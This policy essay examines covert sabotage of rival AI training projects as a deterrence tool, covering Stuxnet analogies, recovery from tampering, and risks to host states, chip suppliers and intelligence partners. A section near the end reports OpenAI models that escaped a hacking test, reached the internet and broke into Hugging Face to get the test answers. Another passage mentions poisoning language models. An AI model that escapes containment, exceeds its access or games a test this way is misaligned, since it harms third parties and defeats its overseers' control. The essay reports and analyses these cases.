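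Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the reasoning behind such proposals. By this reasoning, great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival alone develops artificial superintelligence (a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field), so they will use force to prevent it. They could launch cyberattacks on data centers or even physically attack computing and energy facilities.

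*Superintelligence Strategy* orders the possible actions from least to most severe. States start by spying to learn what a rival is doing. They may then turn to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with a project so that the finished model performs poorly. The paper cites Stuxnet for this step. If sabotage fails, states can launch open cyberattacks, and finally they can bomb the data centers.

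The covert step fits awkwardly into a deterrence strategy, because a government is deterred only if it believes that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. If sabotage makes its new model perform poorly, the government may blame its own engineers, as Iran did when its centrifuges broke. Fast16 remained secret for about twenty years, so it cannot have deterred anyone during that time. Covert sabotage is therefore mostly a way to deny a rival the capability, and deterrence has to come mainly from the open threats at the later steps.

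*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the US government hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is usually defined as AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. At an online event after the report came out, Stokes said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the NSA should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening.

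This proposal is much more limited than a standing threat of sabotage, and an exercise might well persuade officials that intervention was a bad idea. Stokes thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. He also thinks AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because the government would still have to turn it into wealth and power at an acceptable cost. If he is right, a state that sabotages a rival for fear of immediate defeat may be overestimating the danger.

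Supporters of cyber sabotage often hope that it won't bring large-scale retaliation. Iran's response gives this some support, since it answered years of sabotage with attacks on banks, oil companies and Israeli diplomats but did not start a war over it. However, China is far stronger than Iran and could do to American AI projects whatever the United States did to Chinese ones. The two countries might then slow each other down while a third caught up.

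### Saved copies and spare computers

Iran kept most of its centrifuges in one underground plant and had to buy parts abroad in secret. An AI developer can recover from some kinds of damage much more easily. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if an attack crashes the computers, they can resume from the latest copy and may lose only hours or days of work.

Hidden tampering causes a longer delay, because it also spoils the copies saved after it began. In a hypothetical 90-day training run, sabotage begins on day 30 and the developers notice it on day 60. They spend 10 days finding the cause, then restart from the copy saved on day 30, with 60 days of work left. On the same computers, they finish on day 130, 40 days late. With twice the computing power, they could do the remaining work in 30 days and finish on day 100, only 10 days late.

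The example overstates how much time the developers would save, because doubling the number of computers does not quite halve the time. A company might also take the extra machines from its researchers' experiments or from paying customers, which would shift some of the delay to other work. Still, Iran could not have made up a month's lost enrichment by taking centrifuges from other work.

AI developers can also test an unfinished model directly, by giving it problems to solve and comparing the results with those of earlier models. The Iranian engineers in Albright's account supposedly had only simulations to go by. Direct testing should expose crude tampering, but subtle tampering would be harder to recognize because training runs sometimes go badly for ordinary reasons. A saboteur might escape notice by doing no more damage than bad luck could explain, but that might be too little to matter.

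Because AI methods change quickly, a company whose training run failed might start its next model with better methods instead of repeating the run. Its delay could then be shorter than the time it had lost. Software that the attackers had learned to corrupt might also be out of date within months. The makers of fast16 had to follow their target through about ten versions of two commercial programs, while an AI company writes much of its own software and can change it at any time.

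Sabotage that only partly works can also be dangerous. A damaged model might pass its tests, go on sale and fail in ways nobody had checked for. Albright doubts that fast16's false results would have reached a real weapon, because the engineers would have noticed them first. But an AI company under pressure to release a product might miss a subtle fault, and the people harmed could include the saboteur's own citizens.

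### Theft, owners and evidence of success

A finished AI model is a set of files, so a thief can copy it much faster than anyone could copy a centrifuge plant. If the target steals a rival's finished model, it can immediately recover months of progress lost to sabotage. A saboteur therefore needs to protect its own models at least as well as it attacks other people's.

An agent with enough access to alter a model could perhaps steal a copy instead. Sabotage slows the rival but gives the saboteur nothing to use, and it may lead to the agent's discovery. *Superpowers and AGI* recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A government following that advice would have to decide whether to sabotage a Chinese project or let it succeed and copy the result. Taking a copy would help the government keep up but would not stop China from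 having the system.

The mutual silence that Carson describes between the superpowers in Korea would be harder to maintain after sabotage of an AI project. Natanz belonged to a government that could call a fire an accident and keep reporters out, but many leading AI projects belong to companies, which answer to investors and customers as well as to officials. A company might hide an intrusion to protect its reputation or announce one to explain a late product. Its government may want to keep quiet to avoid a crisis, but it cannot count on every employee and outside investigator to cooperate.

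If an attack on a privately owned AI project went beyond the project, it could also stop the work of any other businesses renting computers in the same data center. Fast16 avoided this problem by acting only on very specific calculations. That precision required detailed knowledge of what one group of engineers was doing, which an attacker might not have for a rival's most secret AI project.

The saboteur would then have to find out whether the attack had worked. At Natanz, international inspectors could count the centrifuges that Iran removed. Outsiders can see much less when an AI project falls behind. A company's products give some indication of its progress, but it may never release its most advanced models. If its next product disappoints, a spy would still have to learn whether the sabotage, a design mistake or a shortage of chips was responsible.

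Without that information, a government is likely to misjudge how much it has delayed the project. It may relax too soon if it overestimates the delay, or attack again or use open force against a project already in trouble if it underestimates it. The American officials who credited Stuxnet with up to two years of delay had inspectors' counts and intercepted conversations, and their estimate was still probably too high.

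### What a lost month is worth

Delaying Iran's nuclear program was useful mainly because it gave sanctions and diplomacy time to work. In a race between two AI projects, the value of a delay also depends on the size of the lead. A one-month delay to the leading project erases a third of a three-month lead but only a twelfth of a one-year lead.

Repeated sabotage could close a lead. If the leader loses a fraction *f* of its working time to sabotage, and its rival works without interruption at the leader's normal speed, the rival gains *f* months on the leader every month. It therefore closes a lead of *L* months in *L*/*f* months. The table gives results for some invented leads.

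| Leader's advantage | Share lost with one month's delay | Time to catch up if the leader loses one month in four | Time to catch up if the leader loses one month in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | 12 months | 30 months |
| 6 months | 17% | 24 months | 60 months |
| 12 months | 8% | 48 months | 120 months |

Judging by the figures, one successful operation could matter in a close race, but closing a longer lead would take a campaign lasting years. The attackers would have to keep their access throughout, and the leader would have to refrain from sabotaging them in return. If both sides lost a quarter of their time, the lead would stay the same.

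A state already ahead would use sabotage to increase its lead. An American operation that delayed China by a month could extend a six-month lead to seven months, which is probably not worth much risk of a crisis. The same delay might be worth a great deal if China were about to overtake the United States, or if Washington needed the time to finish a safety test or negotiate an agreement.

A month's delay could also matter more at some times than at others. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, a project that is one month behind may have a much weaker model. An attack just before such a speed-up would therefore help the saboteur more than an earlier attack that caused the same delay. But the saboteur would need to know when the speed-up was coming, which would require knowing more about its rival's project than governments usually can.

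Such calculations also assume that somebody can measure the lead. If intelligence agencies think a rival is between three and nine months behind, a one-month delay is smaller than the uncertainty in their estimate, so they might not be able to tell whether the lead had changed.

### Would covert sabotage work?

Peter Wildeford and Jason Ross Arnold have criticized MAIM, arguing between them that states could not see enough of a rival's progress to know when to act, and that sabotage might do too little to stop a determined project. The first objection is especially serious if a project can advance through a better method that requires no new building or visible chip purchases. Stokes likewise warns that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable, so officials might not know when China had reached the stage where they had planned to intervene.

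Poor visibility produces false alarms as well as missed warnings. Suppose that one in ten suspicious projects is a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies flag 80 percent of the real bids and 20 percent of the harmless projects. Out of 100 projects, they would flag 8 real bids and 18 harmless projects, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs whenever the real danger is rare and the intelligence is mediocre.

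In one respect this favors covert sabotage over bombing, because quietly spoiling a harmless training run has less severe consequences than bombing a data center by mistake. But the lower stakes also make it easier for officials to approve sabotage on weak evidence. They may sabotage far more projects than they would consider bombing, and each operation creates another chance of discovery.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics, defending deterrence as the best option available. By that standard, MAIM only has to work better than an unrestrained race or an agreement that neither side can verify. A supporter can also argue that deterrence has never required perfect intelligence, and that a government considering a dangerous project would have to allow that foreign spies might already know about it.

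That answer is reasonable on visibility, at least for very large projects that need thousands of people and huge amounts of electricity. It is less helpful on the weak effect of covert sabotage. A supporter of MAIM can say that states can move on to open attacks if covert sabotage fails. This may strengthen deterrence, but it gives up Stuxnet's main appeal to Washington, which was as a substitute for an air strike. If open attack follows failed sabotage, a weak covert operation makes an air strike more likely.

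Publicity may further weaken covert sabotage, because a target that expects sabotage is harder to discourage. Advocates of MAIM have openly proposed that states spoil each other's training runs, which gives AI companies a reason to look for tampering. A company could even blame foreign sabotage for a failure it caused itself and keep spending money on a poor design.

Suspicion also harms the target. Zero Day argues that Stuxnet kept harming Iran's program after its discovery, because engineers wondered whether every fault was sabotage. An AI company in the same position might check its software repeatedly, limit what employees can see and dismiss people it does not trust. All of this would slow its research even if nobody was attacking it. A rival can cause some of that delay just by making the threat believable, but this would also encourage the company to improve its defenses.

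Companies have good reasons to improve their defenses anyway, since protection against sabotage also helps keep competitors from stealing their models. As defenses improve, a government that wants to stop a project may no longer be able to do so covertly, leaving open attack as its only option. Something like this may have happened in Iran, which had improved its defenses against cyber sabotage well before the bombing of 2025, although its weakened military position was probably a more important reason for the attack.

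Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, nevertheless treat resilience as a way to prevent conflict. Drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want to make the American AI industry better able to withstand disruption. If an attack on a country's AI projects would achieve little, its rivals have less reason to attempt one, and the country has less reason to panic when it suspects one.

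Whether resilience has that effect depends on which defenses improve first. A company can fix a software weakness within days, but spreading its computers over many sites or protecting them against bombs takes years. In the meantime, its projects may be well protected against hackers but still exposed to missiles. A rival that believed it was about to lose the race would then have a strong reason to strike before the new sites were ready, much as Ehud Barak wanted to keep the option of attacking Iran before its program entered the zone of immunity.

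## Whether covert disruption of AI projects eases or worsens allies' fears

An advanced AI project usually depends on several countries. Its computers may be in one country, its chips may come from another, and a foreign intelligence service may know best how to gain access to it. A government that sabotages a rival's project will therefore often need other countries' help, or expose them to retaliation even without consulting them.

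Analysts mostly have to infer how those partners would react, because nobody has publicly confirmed that a state secretly sabotaged the training of a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time). The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that it has never happened, since fast16 stayed secret for about twenty years. There is also little research on how disrupting AI systems could threaten strategic stability, according to RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office.

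The closest public case was an open attack on a company behind the AI frontier. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of Yandex, a Russian internet company, within four days. The first reportedly houses two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI models, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky confirmed the second strike and called it a "tit-for-tat response" after Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, as *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports.

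Nobody has independently confirmed that the supercomputers were damaged. Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra*, a Czech news report, adds that the drones at the first site may have been aimed at a neighboring factory, and that the most powerful of the three machines no longer ranks among the world's hundred fastest. The strikes suggest that a state at war will attack an AI company's computers and acknowledge it publicly, but they are a poor guide to what partners risk when a state does this secretly in peacetime.

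### Host states

A host state has good reasons to prefer a covert operation to an air strike on a rival's data centers. For an open strike, it might have to lend bases or airspace, perhaps after a vote in parliament, and explain to the public why the country is helping to start a war. Hackers working from elsewhere need none of this. If the operation stays secret, the host keeps its foreign investment and its trade with both sides.

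But the host has no say in an operation that could bring retaliation on its territory, and large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect. Iran's attack on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf gives some idea of what a host could suffer.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A nearby explosion damaged a third data center, in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, AWS had divided its Emirati facilities into three zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers' services could keep running if one zone failed. The drones disabled two of the three zones. A ride-hailing company, payment firms and several large banks reported disruptions.

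The data centers were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Mint reported that AWS said that month it could not restore data held only at two of the facilities, though most customers had recovered from backups or surviving copies. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports permanent losses in both countries.

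Iran's drone strikes on Amazon in the Emirates and Bahrain came during an open war, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, so they are not evidence that Iran would have responded the same way to a secret operation. In 2012, when Iran was under sanctions and covert attack, it allegedly responded with cyberattacks on Saudi and Qatari energy companies, a much milder response. The Emirates and Bahrain also host American forces, so Iran would probably have attacked them even if Amazon had built nothing there.

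Iran's stated reason is more relevant to covert action. The Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain facility because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment, and an American military contractor said sensitive government work stayed in US-only facilities. The Guards may have claimed an accident as a success, since Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone.

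Bahrain's government could hardly have settled the argument, because it would have needed to know what a foreign military was running inside a private company's building. If a rival discovered sabotage and claimed that the attackers had used computers in a host country, the host would have the same difficulty and might not know whether the claim was true.

About a month after the strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American technology companies as possible targets in the Gulf. It also threatened but did not strike a $30 billion data center in the Emirates that is part of the Stargate project. In July, Iranian state-linked media claimed that cruise missiles had hit Amazon's central facility in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

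A rival that cannot reach data centers on the saboteur's own soil may attack one in a host state instead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states incapable of cyberattacks and sabotage may see few other ways to survive when an opponent nears a decisive advantage. Such a state would find it much easier to send drones to the Gulf than to Texas.

Hosts may also fear abandonment more after a covert operation than in an open war. Washington can send air defenses in an open war and say why, but after a covert operation it might have to choose between protecting the host and keeping up its denial, because new air defenses around a data center would suggest that it expected retaliation.

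In November 2026 President Trump said he would block US companies from building data centers overseas or impose a "tremendous tax" on them, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), a news digest from an Australian policy institute. This might spare some countries from becoming targets, but it could give those that already host American data centers another reason to worry that Washington would care less about defending them.

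### Suppliers of chips and chip-making machines

Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and the machines that print their finest features come from the Dutch company ASML. When a government bans sales to a rival, suppliers lose customers and their governments have to take sides in public. Covert sabotage would let suppliers keep selling, and their parliaments would not have to vote on the matter.

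There is no known case of AI sabotage through a supplier, so the effects on suppliers can only be inferred. *Superintelligence Strategy* does list chip factories among the places where insiders could tamper with a rival's project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world where states hold back AI by threatening to sabotage each other, and it counts destroying chip supply chains among the more extreme steps.

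A saboteur could tamper with the rival's own chip factory. If the rival buys chips abroad, the saboteur could tamper with them in transit, as the CIA did with power supplies bound for Iran. The supplier might not know, but would still have to explain the sabotaged chips to its other customers.

As an invented example, suppose a ban on sales to the rival would cost a supplier $2 billion a year. Tampering would cost it nothing unless someone found out, in which case it would lose a fifth of its $50 billion in worldwide sales, or $10 billion. If the chance of discovery is 30 percent, the expected loss is $3 billion, which is more than the ban would cost. But the saboteur has little reason to count this loss, because the supplier bears it.

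The target could even blame a supplier that had only followed export rules. The Yandex supercomputers use Nvidia processors designed in the United States, and Mint notes that Russia has had trouble getting advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine. Damage that an unrestricted company could repair in weeks might therefore disable a Russian machine permanently. The target could then see the export controls and the attack as parts of one plan, even if different governments were responsible and had never discussed it.

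Taiwan would have the most to fear, because China claims the island and might treat doctored Taiwanese chips as a hostile act by Taiwan. Taiwan depends on the United States for its defense, so it could find it hard to object if it learned of an American operation. Suppliers would be safer if saboteurs attacked the rival's training data instead, because that would not require tampering with chips. Help Net Security describes research in which corrupting a language model took a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, however large the training dataset.

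### Intelligence partners and the dispute of 2016

An intelligence partner gains more from covert action than a host or supplier does. It can help an ally against a dangerous rival without a public vote, and it learns something about the ally's plans. The danger is that the ally will use the partner's help or territory for something the partner never agreed to, as may have happened to the Dutch cabinet over Stuxnet. In 2016, American officials argued about a similar problem before an operation began.

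That November, US Cyber Command launched Operation Glowing Symphony against the propaganda of the Islamic State. Its hackers obtained administrator passwords, deleted battlefield videos and other files, and changed the passwords to lock the propagandists out. The websites they entered were in 35 countries, many of them American allies, according to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*, which relays the Washington Post's reporting.

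The National Security Archive's *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* describes a disagreement among US officials over whether to tell other countries, especially Germany, about the operation beforehand. CIA director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI director James Comey and director of national intelligence James Clapper thought that acting without telling these countries could damage relations with them. Defense Secretary Ash Carter, General Joseph Dunford and Admiral Michael Rogers, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command, worried that if these countries were told, the news would leak and the operation would fail.

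Washington eventually notified 15 countries, and Cyber Command pursued targets in only five or six. The operation began weeks late. A former official told the Post to imagine how Americans would react if an ally did the same to servers in the United States without warning (repeated in The Washington Times, 2017).

Deleting the material could also have deprived allied agencies of a source, since they were quietly watching some of the same Islamic State accounts. One former official called it "a classic debate of collect vs destroy." The Defense Post adds that some American agencies feared losing the cooperation of foreign police in counterterrorism. In a slide that Cox, a reporter for Vice, found among the released documents, military planners assessed the political risk from "Third Party Host Targets Worldwide" separately from the risk from Russia and China.

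The allies in this case had no wish to protect the Islamic State. An ally that trades heavily with China would have much more to lose from an attack on a Chinese AI project, and would be more likely to object. It might also have its own spies in the project. If sabotage led to a search for intruders, the ally could lose them, much as the United States lost the Flame spyware after Israel's attack on Iran's oil industry.

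Allies also compete with each other in AI, whereas they were not competitors in the case of Iran's centrifuges. If the French or British government had helped American agencies sabotage another country's AI model, a company at home whose own new model performed badly might wonder whether those agencies had sabotaged it too. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a government that takes part in covert sabotage knows firsthand that its ally has the tools to do it.

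### An attack that no government ordered

Partners may also get the blame for attacks their ally had nothing to do with, and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) make this more likely. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers over a weekend. The company used an AI model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. It identified how the intruder got in and which passwords it took, but not who was behind the attack or which model the intruder ran on. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

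On July 21 OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The company had been testing their hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. OpenAI's statement came five days after the break-in was disclosed and about ten days after it happened, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI and Hugging Face still gave different accounts of how the models got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

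*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) predicts that confident attribution will become impossible. The Hugging Face case supports a weaker claim. AI helped the victim work out very quickly what had happened, but the public learned who was responsible only because OpenAI disclosed it. A government that had ordered the attack would have kept quiet, though its intelligence services might still have revealed its role. Attributing a state attack could therefore take more or less time than the five days in this case.

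Identifying the model would not necessarily have identified the attacker. Hugging Face thought the intruder might be running on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on one that anyone could download. The models had also used other people's accounts on four outside services, and had relayed traffic through one of them. An investigator who traced the traffic only to that account could have blamed its owner, even though nobody had staged a false flag.

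If the models had broken into a Chinese AI company during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials could well have taken it for an American government operation. American officials could not have explained the break-in until they heard from OpenAI, and a guilty government might also say that a company's software did it by accident. A country whose servers had relayed the attack would have known even less and might have had to answer Chinese accusations first.

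People can also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. In November 2026, outages hit American airlines, banks, Microsoft services and an internal NSA network within about a week. Senior officials told Congress they had found no evidence of a cyberattack, according to ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). The NSA outage followed repairs to software flaws that AI tools had helped researchers exploit. A company that expects sabotage may not believe the innocent explanation if a training run fails during a similar hurried repair.

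### One strike or many operations

*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence by sabotage is likely to be temporary because hardware and methods keep improving. A government relying on covert action would therefore have to keep repeating it, and the risk to its partners would grow each time.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an open strike has a 50 percent chance of provoking retaliation against a partner. A covert operation has a 30 percent chance of being exposed and, if exposed, a 30 percent chance of provoking such retaliation, so the risk from one operation is 9 percent. If the operations are independent, the chance of at least one retaliation over *n* operations is 1 − 0.91ⁿ. That is about 43 percent for six operations and 53 percent for eight, so eight covert operations are slightly riskier for the partner than one open strike.

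| Chance of exposure | Chance of retaliation if exposed | Risk from one operation | Risk from six | Risk from eight | Operations needed to exceed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 3% | 17% | 22% | 23 |
| 60% | 10% | 6% | 31% | 39% | 12 |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 43% | 53% | 8 |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 62% | 73% | 5 |
| 30% | 60% | 18% | 70% | 80% | 4 |

The result also depends on the risk from the open strike. If that risk is 80 percent, covert action is safer for the partner for up to 17 operations at 9 percent each. If it is 25 percent, the limit is three operations.

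Real operations would not be independent. The saboteur may not know how good the rival's defenses are. Suppose it thinks the defenses are equally likely to expose half of all operations or one in ten. The average chance of exposure is still 30 percent, but the risk from eight operations falls from 53 to about 47 percent, because a run of undetected operations suggests that the defenses are poor. The rival may also lose patience. If the chance of retaliation after exposure starts at 30 percent and rises by five points with each operation, the total risk passes 50 percent at the sixth.

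The comparison so far assumes that sabotage replaces the strike. If six covert operations fail and the open strike follows anyway, the partner's total risk is about 72 percent, compared with 50 percent from the strike alone. With these numbers, six operations make the partner safer only if they reduce the chance of a strike from certainty to less than about 24 percent. Israel pursued both at once, so a partner should not assume that sabotage will replace a strike.

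On the other hand, retaliation for sabotage would probably do less harm than retaliation for an open strike. Stokes thinks bombing carries the most risk of escalation, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. If retaliation for an open strike did five times as much harm as retaliation for sabotage, it would take 28 covert operations for a partner's expected losses to exceed those from one strike. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines on AI, so a partner cannot be sure that retaliation for sabotage will be mild.

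Few partners could do this calculation anyway, because they would not know how many covert operations their ally had carried out. A partner can count open strikes and prepare for the rival's response. If it suspects covert action, it may overestimate the number of operations and distance itself from an ally that is acting carefully, or underestimate it and fail to prepare.

### What partners could ask for

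Consulting allies beforehand is the obvious remedy, and the 2016 operation suggests that it can work. Washington told 15 governments and the news did not leak, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. But one success is weak evidence, because even if each government had a one-in-ten chance of leaking, all 15 would keep the secret about one time in five. If each had a 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26 percent with 15 governments and 51 percent with 35. This is a good reason to tell only the governments whose territory or help the operation needs.

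Consultation also takes time. Other agencies were slow to give their views on Glowing Symphony, which hindered the operation even after it had begun, according to documents at the National Security Archive. A few weeks' delay would matter more against an AI project, because the training run might be over by then, whereas the Islamic State's propaganda would still have been there. A partner that is consulted also loses its best excuse, which is that it did not know. After the 2021 blackout at Natanz, Iran's foreign minister threatened any power that had known about it, so a government that knows and does nothing may be in more danger than one that was never told.

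A right of refusal would make that danger easier to accept, since the partner could stop an operation it thought reckless. But the partner would need to know the target, the method and the rough timing to make that decision, which is much more than it would learn from simple advance notice, and it would still know all of this after refusing. The ally planning the operation may then look for another route or not ask next time. A partner could reasonably demand a veto only over operations that use its territory, companies or agents, which would limit how many people know about covert operations.

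That would cover the Netherlands over Stuxnet and Germany in 2016, but not the Gulf states. An American operation against computers in China might not use anything in the Emirates, but China could still retaliate there. Giving a veto to every country within reach of the rival's missiles would make covert action nearly impossible, so hosts like the Emirates will probably remain without one.

During Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command also considered passing information about some targets to allied partners and letting them act. The military normally holds such information closely (C4ISRNET, 2020). If a rival were renting computers in an allied country, the ally could shut them down under its own laws. The ally would have full control but would be acting more or less openly, so a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the rival might prefer not to receive the information.

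Agreeing on limits to targets reveals less, because the partners can settle them years ahead without discussing any operation. They might rule out chip factories in allied countries, data centers that also serve hospitals or banks, and any code that spreads by itself. Fast16 suggests that saboteurs can be this selective if they know enough about the target. But if the list leaked, the rival could move its training runs into the kinds of buildings that the allies had promised not to attack. The partners would also have trouble checking that the ally carrying out the sabotage was keeping its promise, since any violations would be secret too.

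Partners could also plan for exposure by agreeing in advance on who will speak first, whether a partner that had no part in the operation may say so, and what help it will get if the rival retaliates. But a document that sets out what Bahrain should say after an American cyberattack on China would look like proof of Bahrain's consent if a spy stole it. A plan that covered any attack on a data center, whatever the cause, would reveal less, and a public promise of air defense or compensation on those terms would reveal no operation at all. Hosts that felt safer, though, might become less careful about what they let their ally do from their territory.

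A host country could make some preparations openly, such as asking cloud companies to keep copies of data abroad. Backups saved most AWS customers after the March strikes, though Mint points out that laws requiring data to stay in the country can hinder this.
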